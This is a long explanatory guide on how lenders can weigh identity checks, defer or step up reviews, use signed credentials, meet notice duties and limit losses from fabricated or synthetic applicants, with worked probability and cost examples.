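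Because nobody can tell a genuine applicant from a fabricated one, the chance of fabrication stays what it was before the check, 1% at one lender and 30% at another, rather than becoming 50%. A sharp picture with every security feature in place is evidence that Ruth is genuine only if a fabricated applicant would have been less likely to send one.

Checks usually lose their value gradually as fakes improve. Suppose that the document check goes on refusing 0.6% of genuine applicants while it accepts more and more of the false ones. At a base rate of 1%, the updated probabilities are:

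| False documents accepted | Chance of fabrication after a pass | After a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 13.8% | 0.14% | 59% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.91% | 14% |
| 99.4% | 1% | 1% |

When the check misses 90% of false documents, a pass is almost no evidence that the applicant is genuine, but a failure still puts the probability of fabrication far above the threshold. A lender might reasonably keep such a check because its failures are informative, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof.

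Once the likelihood ratio reaches 1, the lender can still decide using the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, accepting everyone would earn an average of $148 per applicant, compared with $190 when the document check worked as in the first example. At 30%, the lender would have to refuse everyone. However, relying on the base rate does not meet a bank's legal duty to verify its customers. It is also risky, because a lender known to accept everyone will attract more fabricated applicants, which will raise its base rate.

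The lender can also look for evidence that is harder to fabricate. CalMatters reported that a suspected false student in San Diego appeared on a video call and presented a valid-looking identity document that matched the face on the screen. Staff noticed that the student's internet address placed them in Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. Examining the face for longer would have added little, because a genuine student's face and document would have looked the same. The changing location was more informative, since most genuine students probably would not show it, but it was not conclusive because honest people also use software that hides their location. The next section covers what other evidence to request.

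The lender's remaining option is to limit its loss, L, on a fabricated applicant. Under the acceptance rule, it can accept an applicant if L is below G × (1 − p) / p. When the base rate is 30%, this limit is about $3,360 for applicants who pass the check, so a lender that capped its loss at $3,000 could accept them. If the check provided no information, p would still be 30% and the limit would be $467. These figures assume that the lender still earns $200 from each genuine customer. If halving the loan halves both the profit and the loss, the threshold for p stays at 3.8%. A later section covers loan limits.

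### Deferring the decision

So far we have assumed that the lender must accept or refuse an applicant immediately. It can also defer the decision and pass the case to a person or a further check. Chow's 1970 pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, shows when deferring is best. In that field, "reject" means declining to classify a case, so Chow's "reject rule" applies to applicants the lender defers, not those it refuses.

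*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in modern form. For each case, make the decision with the lowest expected cost, unless deferring costs less. Suppose an applicant has probability p of being fabricated, and a lender loses L by accepting a fabricated applicant and G by refusing a real one. The lender should defer when p × L and (1 − p) × G are both greater than the cost of deferring.

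Suppose that a review costs $20 and always finds the truth:

| Base rate and result | Chance of fabrication | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of refusing | Best action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1%, pass | 0.14% | $7 | $200 | Accept |
| 1%, failure | 59% | $2,960 | $82 | Defer |
| 30%, pass | 5.6% | $281 | $189 | Defer |
| 30%, failure | 98.4% | $4,920 | $3 | Refuse |

When a review costs $20, the lender should defer every applicant whose probability of fabrication is between 0.4% and 90%. The range is this wide because $20 is small compared with the cost of either mistake. It narrows as reviews become more expensive and disappears at $192. Above that price, deciding immediately is always cheaper, even for an applicant exactly at the threshold.

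Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, warns that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates from data, as they usually are. A lender can check a sample of deferred and accepted cases and adjust the limits if the scores prove too optimistic.

Some lenders will also find it hard to measure an honest person's lost account and a fraud loss in the same units. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. The lender can set a maximum average cost of errors among the cases it decides automatically, and decide as many as it can within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases it must decide automatically and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, in which the lender defers the cases with the highest expected cost of error.

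Fixing the share suits a lender with limited staff. At a base rate of 1%, 1,456 of its 100,000 applicants fail the document check, and reviewers with time for only 500 should start with the cases where a review saves the most. Reviewers also make mistakes, and some are better at certain cases than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a system that predicts each analyst's errors and assigns cases within each analyst's capacity. In tests with simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the benefit for a real team may differ.

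A lender can safely delay a decision on a loan application because it keeps the money until it decides. Instant payments allow less time for review. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in such payments, models suspicious payments that go through automatically if no analyst reaches them before a deadline. Delaying a loan decision still burdens honest applicants, some of whom will give up or borrow elsewhere, and the lender should count that lost business as a cost of deferring.

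### When a step-up check is worth its price

In practice, a review can be wrong, so the lender needs a way to value imperfect evidence. A step-up check is an additional, usually costlier check that the lender requires of only some applicants. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states a principle for medical tests that also applies to step-up checks: a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens to the patient.

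Suppose that a step-up check costs $15, wrongly refuses 5% of genuine applicants and accepts 10% of fabricated ones. For now, assume that its errors are unrelated to those of the document check. Its value depends on who takes it:

- An applicant who passed at a base rate of 1% has a 0.14% chance of being fabricated. The lender would accept them anyway and earn $193 on average. If it followed the step-up result, it would earn $189 before paying for the check, because it would lose more honest customers than the few frauds it stopped are worth. This check would lose money even if it were free.
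- An applicant who failed at a base rate of 1% has a 59% chance. Passing the step-up check would bring that down to 13%, still well above the threshold, so the lender would refuse either way. It needs much stronger evidence, from a check that accepts fewer than about 2.8% of fabricated applicants.
- An applicant who passed at a base rate of 30% has a 5.6% chance. Without more evidence the lender would refuse them and earn nothing. With the step-up check, it would earn an average of $151 before paying for the check, or $136 afterwards.

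Pauker and Kassirer worked out the limits of this useful range for medical tests, and de Rooij and colleagues give the formulas. Writing FRR and FAR for the further check's false rejection and false acceptance rates, and leaving out its price, the limits for a lender are:

lower limit = FRR × G / (FRR × G + (1 − FAR) × L)

upper limit = (1 − FRR) × G / ((1 − FRR) × G + FAR × L)

For this step-up check, the lower limit is 0.2% and the upper limit is 27.5%. The lender should accept an applicant below the lower limit and refuse one above the upper limit, whatever the result of the check. De Rooij and colleagues add that a test can be a poor choice even between the limits if it is costly or harmful. The $15 price of this check narrows the range in which it is worth running to between 0.55% and 25.4%.

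CalMatters reported that San Diego's colleges asked for proof of identity only from students they had already flagged. Since 11 August 2026, California's college admission system has had to verify every applicant, online or in person, before it passes an application to a college, according to the official memo *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification* (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026). Checking more applicants is the right direction when the base rate is high. If 30% of applicants are false, even one who raises no alarm can be above the threshold for a further check. An ordinary bank has much less reason to check everyone because its base rate is lower.

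### When one fabrication defeats several checks

A lender can multiply the rates at which its checks accept fabricated applicants only if those who pass one check are no more or less likely than the others to pass the next. In that case, three checks that each accept 10% of fabricated applicants would together let through only 0.1%.

Suppose instead that 100 of every 1,000 fabricated applicants use a method that defeats all three checks, and the other 900 use methods that defeat none. Each check accepts 10% of the fabricated applicants when tested alone, and the three together accept the same 10%. That is a hundred times the 0.1% found by multiplying the three rates, and the second and third checks have added nothing. This can easily happen because identity checks often examine the same material. For example, the face comparison and the liveness check may both depend on one video, so an injected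 recording that defeats one may well defeat the other.

The error matters most where the base rate is high. If 30% of applicants are fabricated and the checks refuse nobody genuine, an applicant who passes three checks would seem to have a 0.04% chance of being fabricated. The true chance in this example is 4.1%, which is above the threshold, so the lender would be very confident in accepting applicants it should refuse.

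Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, programs that treat each piece of evidence as independent within each class. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. A lender can still use the ranking to decide whom to review first, but should not compare the probabilities directly with a 3.8% threshold. Elkan recommends finding a cut-off for these scores by experiment.

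The share of fakes that pass both checks is the first check's false acceptance rate multiplied by the second check's rate among fakes that passed the first. Vendors rarely know that second rate, since each tests only its own product. The lender can measure the combined rate by running a set of false applications through the whole process and counting how many pass every check. If it knows only the separate rates, the safe assumption is that the checks together catch no more fakes than the best one alone.

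The $15 step-up check accepts 10% of all fabricated applicants, but it might accept 60% of those who have already passed the document check, because the same skilled forgers are good at both. In that case, at a base rate of 30%, the step-up check's value for applicants who passed the document check falls from $151 to $11 before subtracting its price, so it is no longer worth buying. A cheaper check of something unrelated to the pictures could be worth more, even if its error rate were higher when measured alone.

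Honest applicants' failures can also be related. A cracked camera may cause someone to fail both the document check and the face comparison. Multiplying the pass rates then overstates how many honest people the whole process refuses.

### Choosing without a known base rate

Many lenders can give only a range for their base rate, but that is often enough to decide what to do with an applicant. Before its audit, the lender in the earlier audit example knew that its base rate was between 0.19% and 5.2%, not counting false customers it had never discovered. At every base rate in that range, passing the document check used here is enough to accept an applicant, and failing it is a reason to refuse them or seek more evidence.

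The choice is harder if the range includes 22%, where a pass stops being sufficient. Base rates can move that far. Sacramento's Los Rios district suspected 64% of its applications in early 2025, even after the state had screened them, and about 12% a year later, according to CalMatters. Suppose that a lender thinks its base rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%. Its average result per application under three policies would be:

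| Policy | Base rate 0.3% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuse everyone | $0 | $0 |
| Accept everyone who passes the document check | $196 | −$68 |
| Also require the step-up check of everyone who passes | $173 | $100 |

One cautious approach is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Between the first two policies, that means refusing everyone, since earning nothing is better than losing $68. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between what the lender earns and what it could have earned had it known the base rate. Refusing everyone could cost the lender $196 in missed profit, while accepting everyone who passes could cost it $68, so this approach favours accepting everyone who passes. A lender that says it plans for the worst case should therefore specify which approach it uses.

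The step-up policy removes the need to settle the dispute. Its worst result is a gain of $100, and at a base rate of 0.3% it earns only $23 less than the best policy. But these results depend on the step-up check catching fakes that the document check missed. If the step-up check accepts 60% of those fakes, the $100 gain becomes a loss of about $3.

One objection to worst-case rules is that they refuse too many people. If the lender allows for any base rate up to 100%, the rule of the best worst case requires it to refuse everyone, whatever it knows about its customers. Even with a range that ends at 30%, refusing everyone who passed would turn away 69,580 honest people to keep out 4,140 false ones. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for studying how software and fraud analysts share decisions, notes that a wrongly refused applicant may be unable to open an account or get credit. Software trained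 on the bank data behind it tends to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 or over than about younger people.

The objection is convincing against a lender that refuses everyone because it assumes a base rate nobody has good reason to expect. It is weaker against the ordinary threshold, which weighs the two mistakes instead of assuming the worst, but a lender using that threshold may still refuse 25 honest people to avoid one false customer. Some banks therefore set a separate limit on wrongful refusals. *FairGBM* (2022) describes account-opening data from a large European bank, with a requirement to block no more than 5% of legitimate customers. The step-up policy in the table would slightly exceed that limit, because its two checks together refuse 5.6% of genuine applicants. The lender could meet the limit by giving some of those who fail the step-up check another way to prove who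 they are.

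## Obtaining further evidence and reviewing refusals

Honest applicants who fail a check need another way to prove who they are. When a lender doubts a flawless image of a licence, it also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the image's appearance. Much of that evidence comes from the agencies that issue identity documents and keep the original records.

None of the options below shows that the applicant will repay. They support the other three claims to different degrees:

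| Evidence | What it supports | Who can provide it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number check | The identity exists | Holders of a number who consent | A thief may know the true details |
| Licence record check | The identity exists and the licence details are true | Licence holders in participating states | The portrait may be false |
| Passport chip | The identity exists and the document is genuine | Passport holders with a suitable phone | Someone else may be using the passport |
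| Mobile licence or European wallet | Both of these and, if enrolment was sound, that the right person is applying | The few who have one so far | An impostor may have enrolled |
| In-person check | The document is genuine and the right person is applying | People who can reach a branch or agent | Staff may miss a forgery or a look-alike |
| Personhood credential | A real person is applying, but not which person | Almost nobody yet | The holder may have sold or lost it |

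### Social Security numbers and licence records

Lenders can now check Social Security numbers electronically instead of using the slow process they had in 2019. A lender sends the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number and gets an answer in real time. The applicant must first give written consent, which can be signed electronically. According to the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, the answer is yes or no, and it also shows which details don't match and whether the records list the number's holder as dead.

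Like other record lookups, this check should stop Laura Finch but not the man posing as Ruth Keller. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the agency forbids lenders and vendors from advertising the service as identity verification.

Ten of the 16 companies that GAO interviewed said that a yes-or-no answer limited the service's usefulness, because a "no" could mean fraud, a typing error or a different surname. One company used the service less because it feared turning away legitimate customers. The agency that runs the service resisted giving more detail at the time, partly because fraudsters might learn how much error its matching tolerates. It now identifies which detail did not match, so a lender can ask a newly married applicant about her surname before refusing her.

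Cost also limits use of the service. Some companies told GAO that they saved money by checking only riskier customers or products, an approach that will miss invented people whose files look ordinary. The Social Security Administration then lowered every fee in April 2025 (*Notice of Tier Fee Decrease*, 2025). A lender now pays $37,125 a year for up to 75,000 checks and $98,000 for up to 200,000. If it checks 100,000 applicants in a year, the last 25,000 checks cost $2.44 each, about five times the average price of the first 75,000.

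A lender can also compare a licence's details with state records through the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the licensing agencies. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that this check may catch some false licences but doesn't compare the portrait with the photograph on record. If someone has changed only the portrait on Ruth's licence, the details will still match.

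### Passport chips

A passport office stores the holder's details and portrait on a chip in the passport and signs them with a private key, a secret number that only the office holds. The lender's app uses the phone to read the chip and checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone can have. If someone has changed one digit of the birth date or one pixel of the portrait, the check fails.

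The signed portrait also makes the comparison with the applicant's selfie more useful, since the applicant did not choose the portrait. But an altered selfie can still defeat the comparison. The chip protects against stolen identities mainly because the thief needs the passport itself. The man in the ABN AMRO case had collected copies of documents, so requiring a chip reading would probably have stopped most of his applications.

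A valid signature shows that the issuer produced the chip's data, but the chip could still be a copy. Many chips support a separate test for copying, and a buyer should ask whether the vendor's software runs it. The signature will also be valid if the passport office issued a genuine passport to an impostor. In the United States, the larger problem is that roughly half the population has no passport and driving licences have no chip.

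### Mobile driving licences in the United States

A mobile driving licence is a signed digital licence kept in a phone app. *About Mobile Driver's Licenses*, a help page from the US government's sign-in service Login.gov, says a photo of a licence on a phone doesn't count. The holder sees which details the lender wants and approves the request, and the lender checks the issuing state's signature. AAMVA runs a service that supplies the states' public keys from one place, according to its *mDL Resources*.

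Coverage is low but growing. When Iowa became the 12th member of the key service in July 2026, AAMVA (2026) said that more than half of the jurisdictions issuing mobile licences now belonged, so fewer than 24 were issuing them. Oklahoma became the 13th member in August, according to AAMVA's *Oklahoma Joins mDL DTS* (2026). The identity company Trinsic counted about 8 million US mobile licences in October 2025, equal to roughly 3% of the number of licensed drivers. Biometric Update's *mDL fragmentation clouds US digital ID landscape as adoption ticks steadily up* reports that about 2 million of these were in Louisiana, whose licence predates the international standard and doesn't comply with it. Four states had not begun work on mobile licences by June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *American mDL uptake suggests digital ID mass adoption caught in the slow lane*.

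A lender that wants to accept mobile licences online also has to support several technical methods, because wallets present the licence in different ways. AAMVA revised its advice to states on internet use in June 2026 (AAMVA, *Now Available*, 2026).

California publishes the most detail. It had issued about 1.9 million mobile licences by June 2026, according to California DMV's *Mobile Driver’s License Pilot Program* (2026), a report from the state's licensing department to its legislature. That is about 7% of the state's drivers, and the law caps the pilot at 15% of them. About 934,000 of the licences are in the department's own app, which doesn't yet support the international standard for online use. The department plans to add that support when demand grows. Apple's and Samsung's wallets can already share the licence with some apps.

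To put a licence in Apple's wallet, the applicant scans the plastic card, takes a selfie and makes a series of face and head movements. Google asks for pictures of the card and a selfie, and Samsung asks for scans of the card and a short video of the face. The issuing department then approves or refuses the request. Lenders examine the same kinds of material, so the department now faces the same problem of telling real documents and faces from generated ones. It is better placed to do this because it has its own photograph of the driver, but every lender that trusts its signature will repeat any mistake it makes.

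When the California DMV issues a mobile licence, it emails any holder who has a verified online account, and the holder can then cancel the licence or report fraud. The DMV describes a case in which one of these emails exposed someone using a stolen identity. This safeguard works only if the victim has an account and reads the email.

After enrolment, the holder unlocks the department's app with a fingerprint, face or PIN. A lender therefore learns only that someone who could unlock the app approved the request. This is good evidence that the enrolled person approved it, but it does not rule out a relative who knows the PIN. The department requires a new enrolment if anyone changes the fingerprints or faces registered on the phone, and each licence in the app must refresh at least every 30 days.

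### The European wallet is late

The European Union's digital identity wallet is a phone app for proving identity and sharing official documents such as a driving licence. By law, it must meet the highest of the EU's three levels of identity assurance. Member states must offer one by 24 December 2026, and from about the end of 2027 banks must accept it if a customer chooses to use it.

Most countries will miss the December deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet by mid-September. Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reported that Romania had launched its own by then, and Burt's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* (2026) described large differences in readiness.

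The latest assessment is gloomier. Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said in early December that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). He expected the wallet in the first half of 2027 and said that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The unfinished requirements may explain why his assessment differs from the September count, since a country can release an app before anyone can certify it. Using the wallet will be optional, so lenders will need another way to check some customers' identities even after every country has launched it.

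### Meeting the applicant

An agent in a branch can handle the licence and see the applicant's face without a camera. This prevents deepfakes and injection attacks, but not printed forgeries or look-alikes, and how well the agent detects those depends on training. In-person checks also exclude people who live far from a branch or cannot travel.

No form of identity evidence can be used to detect a willing front person, someone who opens an account in their own name for another person to use. The identity is real, and the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant. The applicant is hiding only who will use the account, so the lender has to look for signs of this in the account's activity.

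### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder could use a cryptographic method, a zero-knowledge proof, to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website would see a different pseudonym for the same person, so websites could not combine their records to track them, even with the issuer's help.

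The proposal depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. Because of the first limit, enrolment would include an offline step such as appearing in person. The assumption about cryptography dates from 2024 and holds only while the signature scheme remains secure, so issuers need to be able to replace the scheme.

The credential would show a lender that a person is applying, but it would not establish any of the four claims about Ruth Keller, and KYC rules require the lender to know which person is applying. It would be useful to limit repeat applications. If one man tried to open 47 accounts in 47 names, the bank would see the same pseudonym each time.

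That limit has gaps. A person can hold one credential from each issuer, so a bank that accepts five issuers may have to allow one person five accounts. A person could also steal or illicitly buy someone else's credential, and Adler and colleagues list both risks. Because the pseudonyms can't be linked, a fraudster banned by one bank would look new to the next. If lost credentials are hard to replace, honest people lose access to services, but if they are easy to replace, some people will collect several.

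### Do signatures end the contest over appearances?

Advocates argue that signed credentials remain reliable however good fakes become, because a signature is either valid or not. Adler and colleagues argue this for personhood credentials, and the same reasoning applies to chips and mobile licences. The argument holds for data that an issuer has already signed, but it doesn't cover enrolment, where the issuer may still have to judge a selfie, or applicants who have no signed credential.

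Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn that the European wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make people easier to track. A lender has to know its customer's name anyway, so the main added risk is that an issuer or wallet company learns where people bank. Issuers can design their systems to prevent this. For example, the California DMV says its system prevents it from knowing where holders use their licences.

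People also come to depend on the credential's issuer. California's app blocks a mobile licence when the state suspends the driver's right to drive. The suspension doesn't change who the driver is, but it removes one way of proving it to a lender. Other people have no official identity document at all. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 million worldwide.

A lender therefore has to keep a fallback route, and fabricated applicants will choose it. Take the earlier lender with 100,000 applicants, 1% of them fabricated, whose document check refuses 0.6% of genuine licences and accepts 13.8% of false ones. Suppose that every fabricated applicant avoids the signed credential and sends a picture instead:

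| Genuine applicants who use a signed credential | Genuine applicants left on the picture route | Fabricated applicants accepted | Chance of fabrication after passing the picture check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99,000 | 138 | 0.14% |
| 60% | 39,600 | 138 | 0.35% |
| 90% | 9,900 | 138 | 1.4% |
| 97% | 2,970 | 138 | 4.5% |

The lender accepts 138 fabricated applicants in every row, so the credentials have not reduced fraud, but they have made honest applicants without one look more suspicious. Once about 96.5% of genuine applicants use a credential, the probability that an applicant without one is fabricated exceeds the 3.8% threshold from the previous section, even if that applicant passes the picture check. The lender should then ask for more evidence or refuse.

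Credentials let a lender concentrate its costly checks on far fewer people. Fraud falls only if the lender does this, however, and the people checked will disproportionately be those who could not get a credential. California's pilot law prohibits preferential service for people who use the mobile licence instead of the plastic card, so a lender there should take legal advice before letting mobile licence users skip other checks.

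### Which genuine applicants fail

Some groups are wrongly refused more often than others. In the 2024 Homeland Security demonstration, active liveness systems rejected older users more than twice as often as younger ones. At those rates, if 40% of a lender's genuine applicants were 46 or over, that group would receive about 60% of its wrongful refusals. Paravision, which sells a passive system, reports that the later Rally also found higher error rates among older users for some active systems.

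Differences in refusal rates by skin tone vary between products. The 2024 study tested five commercial services on 3,991 people. Two showed no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone, while another refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. A buyer therefore can't assume that such a gap is unavoidable, or that a given product is free of it.

A failed check may be due to the document rather than the selfie. Biometric Update reported that in the Rally's selfie-matching track, most systems had low failure rates for all demographic groups when extracting the portrait from the licence, but a couple failed more often for some groups. The phone can matter even more, as Howard and colleagues found for one system in dim light.

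False acceptance rates can also differ between groups. Only seven of the 16 systems in that track had acceptable false match rates when the impostor resembled the document holder in age, sex and race. If a system confuses members of one group with each other more often, those people are easier to impersonate.

A lender can compare its own refusal rates by age, phone, document type and issuing state. Comparing them by race is harder, because US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race on loans other than mortgages, so a lender will usually have to rely on its vendor's tests. It should ask the vendor for the number of people in each group as well as the rates.

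### What the lender must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse-action notice that states the specific main reasons or explains how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

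If Ruth could supply what is missing, the lender may instead notify her that her application is incomplete, list what it needs and set a reasonable deadline. This is often the better response to a blurred licence or a failed selfie, because it gives her a chance to fix the problem.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice if the refusal is based even partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau and tell Ruth that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. But neither law entitles her to have a person at the lender reconsider the decision. Regulation B covers only credit, so it does not help someone whose application for a savings account fails at the selfie check.

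European law goes further on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. One example in its preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender relying on a contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses biometric data, such as a face comparison, the conditions are stricter and the lender usually needs explicit consent.

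A lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Buying the score from a vendor may not remove the duties either. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so lenders should check the current text.

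### Giving reasons without training forgers

A notice that said "the software found editing around the chin" would help a forger far more than it would help Ruth. If the notice said only "we could not approve your application", a forger would learn little from it, but Ruth would not know what to correct, and the notice would not be specific enough under Regulation B.

The lender can usually resolve this by telling the applicant which claim it could not confirm and how to confirm it, without giving the score or the signal behind it. It might tell Ruth that it could not match her selfie to her licence, and that she can use a passport chip or visit a branch instead. A forger would also learn which check failed, but would already know that if the app stopped at the selfie screen. Limiting retries probably protects the check better than sending a vague letter.

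A US bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it can tell the applicant that it was unable to verify their identity. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company objects that this would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

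A refusal notice can also reveal identity theft if the lender sends it to a validated address. NIST requires the notice after a successful identity check to be sent to such an address.

### Reviewing the refusals among 100,000 applicants

The workload depends mainly on how many genuine applicants the checks refuse. Suppose again that 1% of 100,000 applicants are fabricated, and compare two processes. The first combines good products that refuse 0.6% of genuine applicants at the document check, 1% at the face comparison and 0.5% at the liveness check (the rate Paravision reports for its system). If the errors are unrelated, 2.1% of genuine applicants fail at least one check. The second refuses 15% of genuine applicants, as the median service in the 2024 study did.

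Assume that each process also refuses 900 of the 1,000 fabricated applicants. Of those refused, 70% of the honest people and 30% of the fabricated applicants ask for a review, which takes 15 minutes. Reviewers approve 95% of the honest people and 10% of the fabricated applicants:

| | Good products | Median service |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest applicants refused | 2,065 | 14,850 |
| Fabricated applicants refused | 900 | 900 |
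| Reviews requested | 1,716 | 10,665 |
| Hours of review | 429 | 2,666 |
| Honest applicants approved on review | 1,374 | 9,875 |
| Honest applicants still without a loan | 691 | 4,975 |
| Fabricated applicants approved on review | 27 | 27 |

If a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, the first process needs less than a third of one reviewer's time and the second needs almost two reviewers. Each additional percentage point of honest applicants refused adds 693 reviews, or about 173 hours. A lender should therefore plan for a faulty software update, which could double the queue overnight.

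In both cases, about a third of the wrongly refused applicants still don't get a loan when review is available, mostly because they never ask for a review. Making reviews easier to request would help them, and so would reviewing some refusals without a request. A lender that counts only successful appeals will underestimate its false rejection rate, because the count omits people who gave up.

Fabricated applicants can also exploit review as a second chance to be accepted. Each process accepts 100 of them without review, and reviewers approve another 27. If all 900 refused fabricated applicants asked for a review, reviewers would approve 90, bringing the total accepted to 190.

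People are poor at recognising recent deepfakes, and a reviewer who sees the same selfie as the software beside a "likely fake" score will tend to agree with the score. Reviewers therefore need different evidence from the software's. It is better for the lender to hide the score at first and give the reviewer a Social Security response, a signed credential or the result of a call to a number from an independent record. The lender can measure how well this works by mixing in files it already knows to be genuine or false and counting the reviewers' errors on each kind.

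## Limiting losses on loans to applicants who may not exist

After its checks and reviews, the lender in the last example still accepts 127 fabricated applicants. If it lends each of them $8,000 and they all disappear, it loses about $1 million. Starting them at $500 each limits the possible loss to $63,500 until the lender has seen how they behave.

A bank can restrict a false customer's deposit account while it finishes checking, but a lender may already have paid out the loan. The lender can still choose how much to lend at first and set the conditions for lending more. The usual condition is paying on time, but someone using an invented identity can do that to get a larger loan.

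### Borrowers who repay at first

The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) explains that the industry definition of synthetic identity fraud is based on the identity, not on payment behaviour. A borrower with a perfect payment record can therefore still be synthetic. Some people use a false identity to get housing or a bank account and do not intend to default.

Some applicants plan to default from the start. The Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme* describes borrowers who never make a payment and others who first build a good credit record, which takes longer but can bring in more money.

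The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives an example of the slower pattern. In 2013 the US Justice Department charged 18 people over a scheme that used more than 7,000 synthetic identities to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards, thousands of them with low limits. The group made small purchases and regular payments until the limits rose, then spent the full amount and stopped paying. It stole more than $200 million over about ten years, or roughly $28,000 per identity. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty.

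The card issuers had started with low limits, but this did not protect them because they raised the limits in return for behaviour that the group easily imitated without generative AI.

### What the loss estimates measure

Estimates of the total cost vary widely. The Federal Reserve cites estimates from Auriemma Group, a consulting firm, and FiVerity, which runs an anti-fraud platform. The largest of these appears in the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). The credit bureau TransUnion measures exposure, the total credit that synthetic identities can draw on. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) reports TransUnion's figure for 2024.

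| Company | Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Auriemma | 2016 | $6 billion | Lenders' losses, without car lenders or merchants' store cards |
| FiVerity | 2020 | $20 billion | Losses of US financial institutions |
| FiVerity | 2023 | $35 billion | Losses from synthetic identity fraud |
| TransUnion | 2024 | $3.3 billion | Credit available to synthetic identities, whether or not they used it |

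FiVerity's figure for losses in 2023 is more than ten times the credit that TransUnion found synthetic identities could draw on a year later. Borrowers can't normally default on far more than lenders made available to them, so the two companies must be counting different things. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) warns that its estimates cover only the types of credit it measured and that the true exposure may be larger.

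Reported losses from all new-account fraud, with stolen as well as synthetic identities, were $6.2 billion in 2024, according to a Federal Reserve article. That figure probably leaves out many loans to synthetic borrowers that lenders wrote off as bad debt. For the same reason, many experts thought even FiVerity's estimate of $20 billion was too low, according to the Federal Reserve. Any estimate of these hidden losses depends on assumptions, and FiVerity has a commercial interest in a high number.

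The average loss per case differs just as much. Auriemma put it at a little over $15,000, which implies just under 400,000 cases in 2016. FiVerity's average, which the Federal Reserve cites elsewhere, is $90,000. Dividing FiVerity's two totals by that average gives about 220,000 and 390,000 cases. Its totals are therefore larger because its loss per case is higher, and they are poor evidence that the number of synthetic borrowers has grown.

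Figures for individual lenders are more useful for setting limits. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) cites two companies that worked with data from smaller institutions. SentiLink found synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts and estimated that the share could reach 2.7% at some lenders. Coalesce estimated that synthetic borrowers held less than 1% of loans but caused slightly more than 20% of losses, with an average loss 4.6 times that of an ordinary default. This implies that synthetic borrowers accounted for about one default in 20. These figures may not apply to large banks, and they predate current AI tools.

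### When a low first limit makes fabrication unprofitable

Halving a loan doesn't change the acceptance threshold if it halves both the profit and the loss, as the section on accepting applicants showed. A low first limit can still help, because a fraudster has to pay the same amount to obtain a fabricated identity and get it past the checks, however small the loan is.

Suppose that a lender makes a first loan of A for one year and offers a second loan of B to everyone who repays. A fabricated borrower spends F on the identity and on passing the checks, and M on looking like an ordinary customer for a year. The interest rate is r, and q is the probability that the lender discovers the borrower after the first repayment but before the second loan. The borrower can keep the first loan or repay it and try to keep the second:

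gain from keeping the first loan = A − F

average gain from waiting for the second = (1 − q) × B − r × A − M − F

Fabrication is unprofitable only if both are below zero. Suppose that F is $600, M is $400, r is 10% and q is 50%. All these amounts are invented:

| First loan | Second loan | Gain from keeping the first | Average gain from waiting for the second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,400 | −$200 |
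| $500 | $2,000 | −$100 | −$50 |
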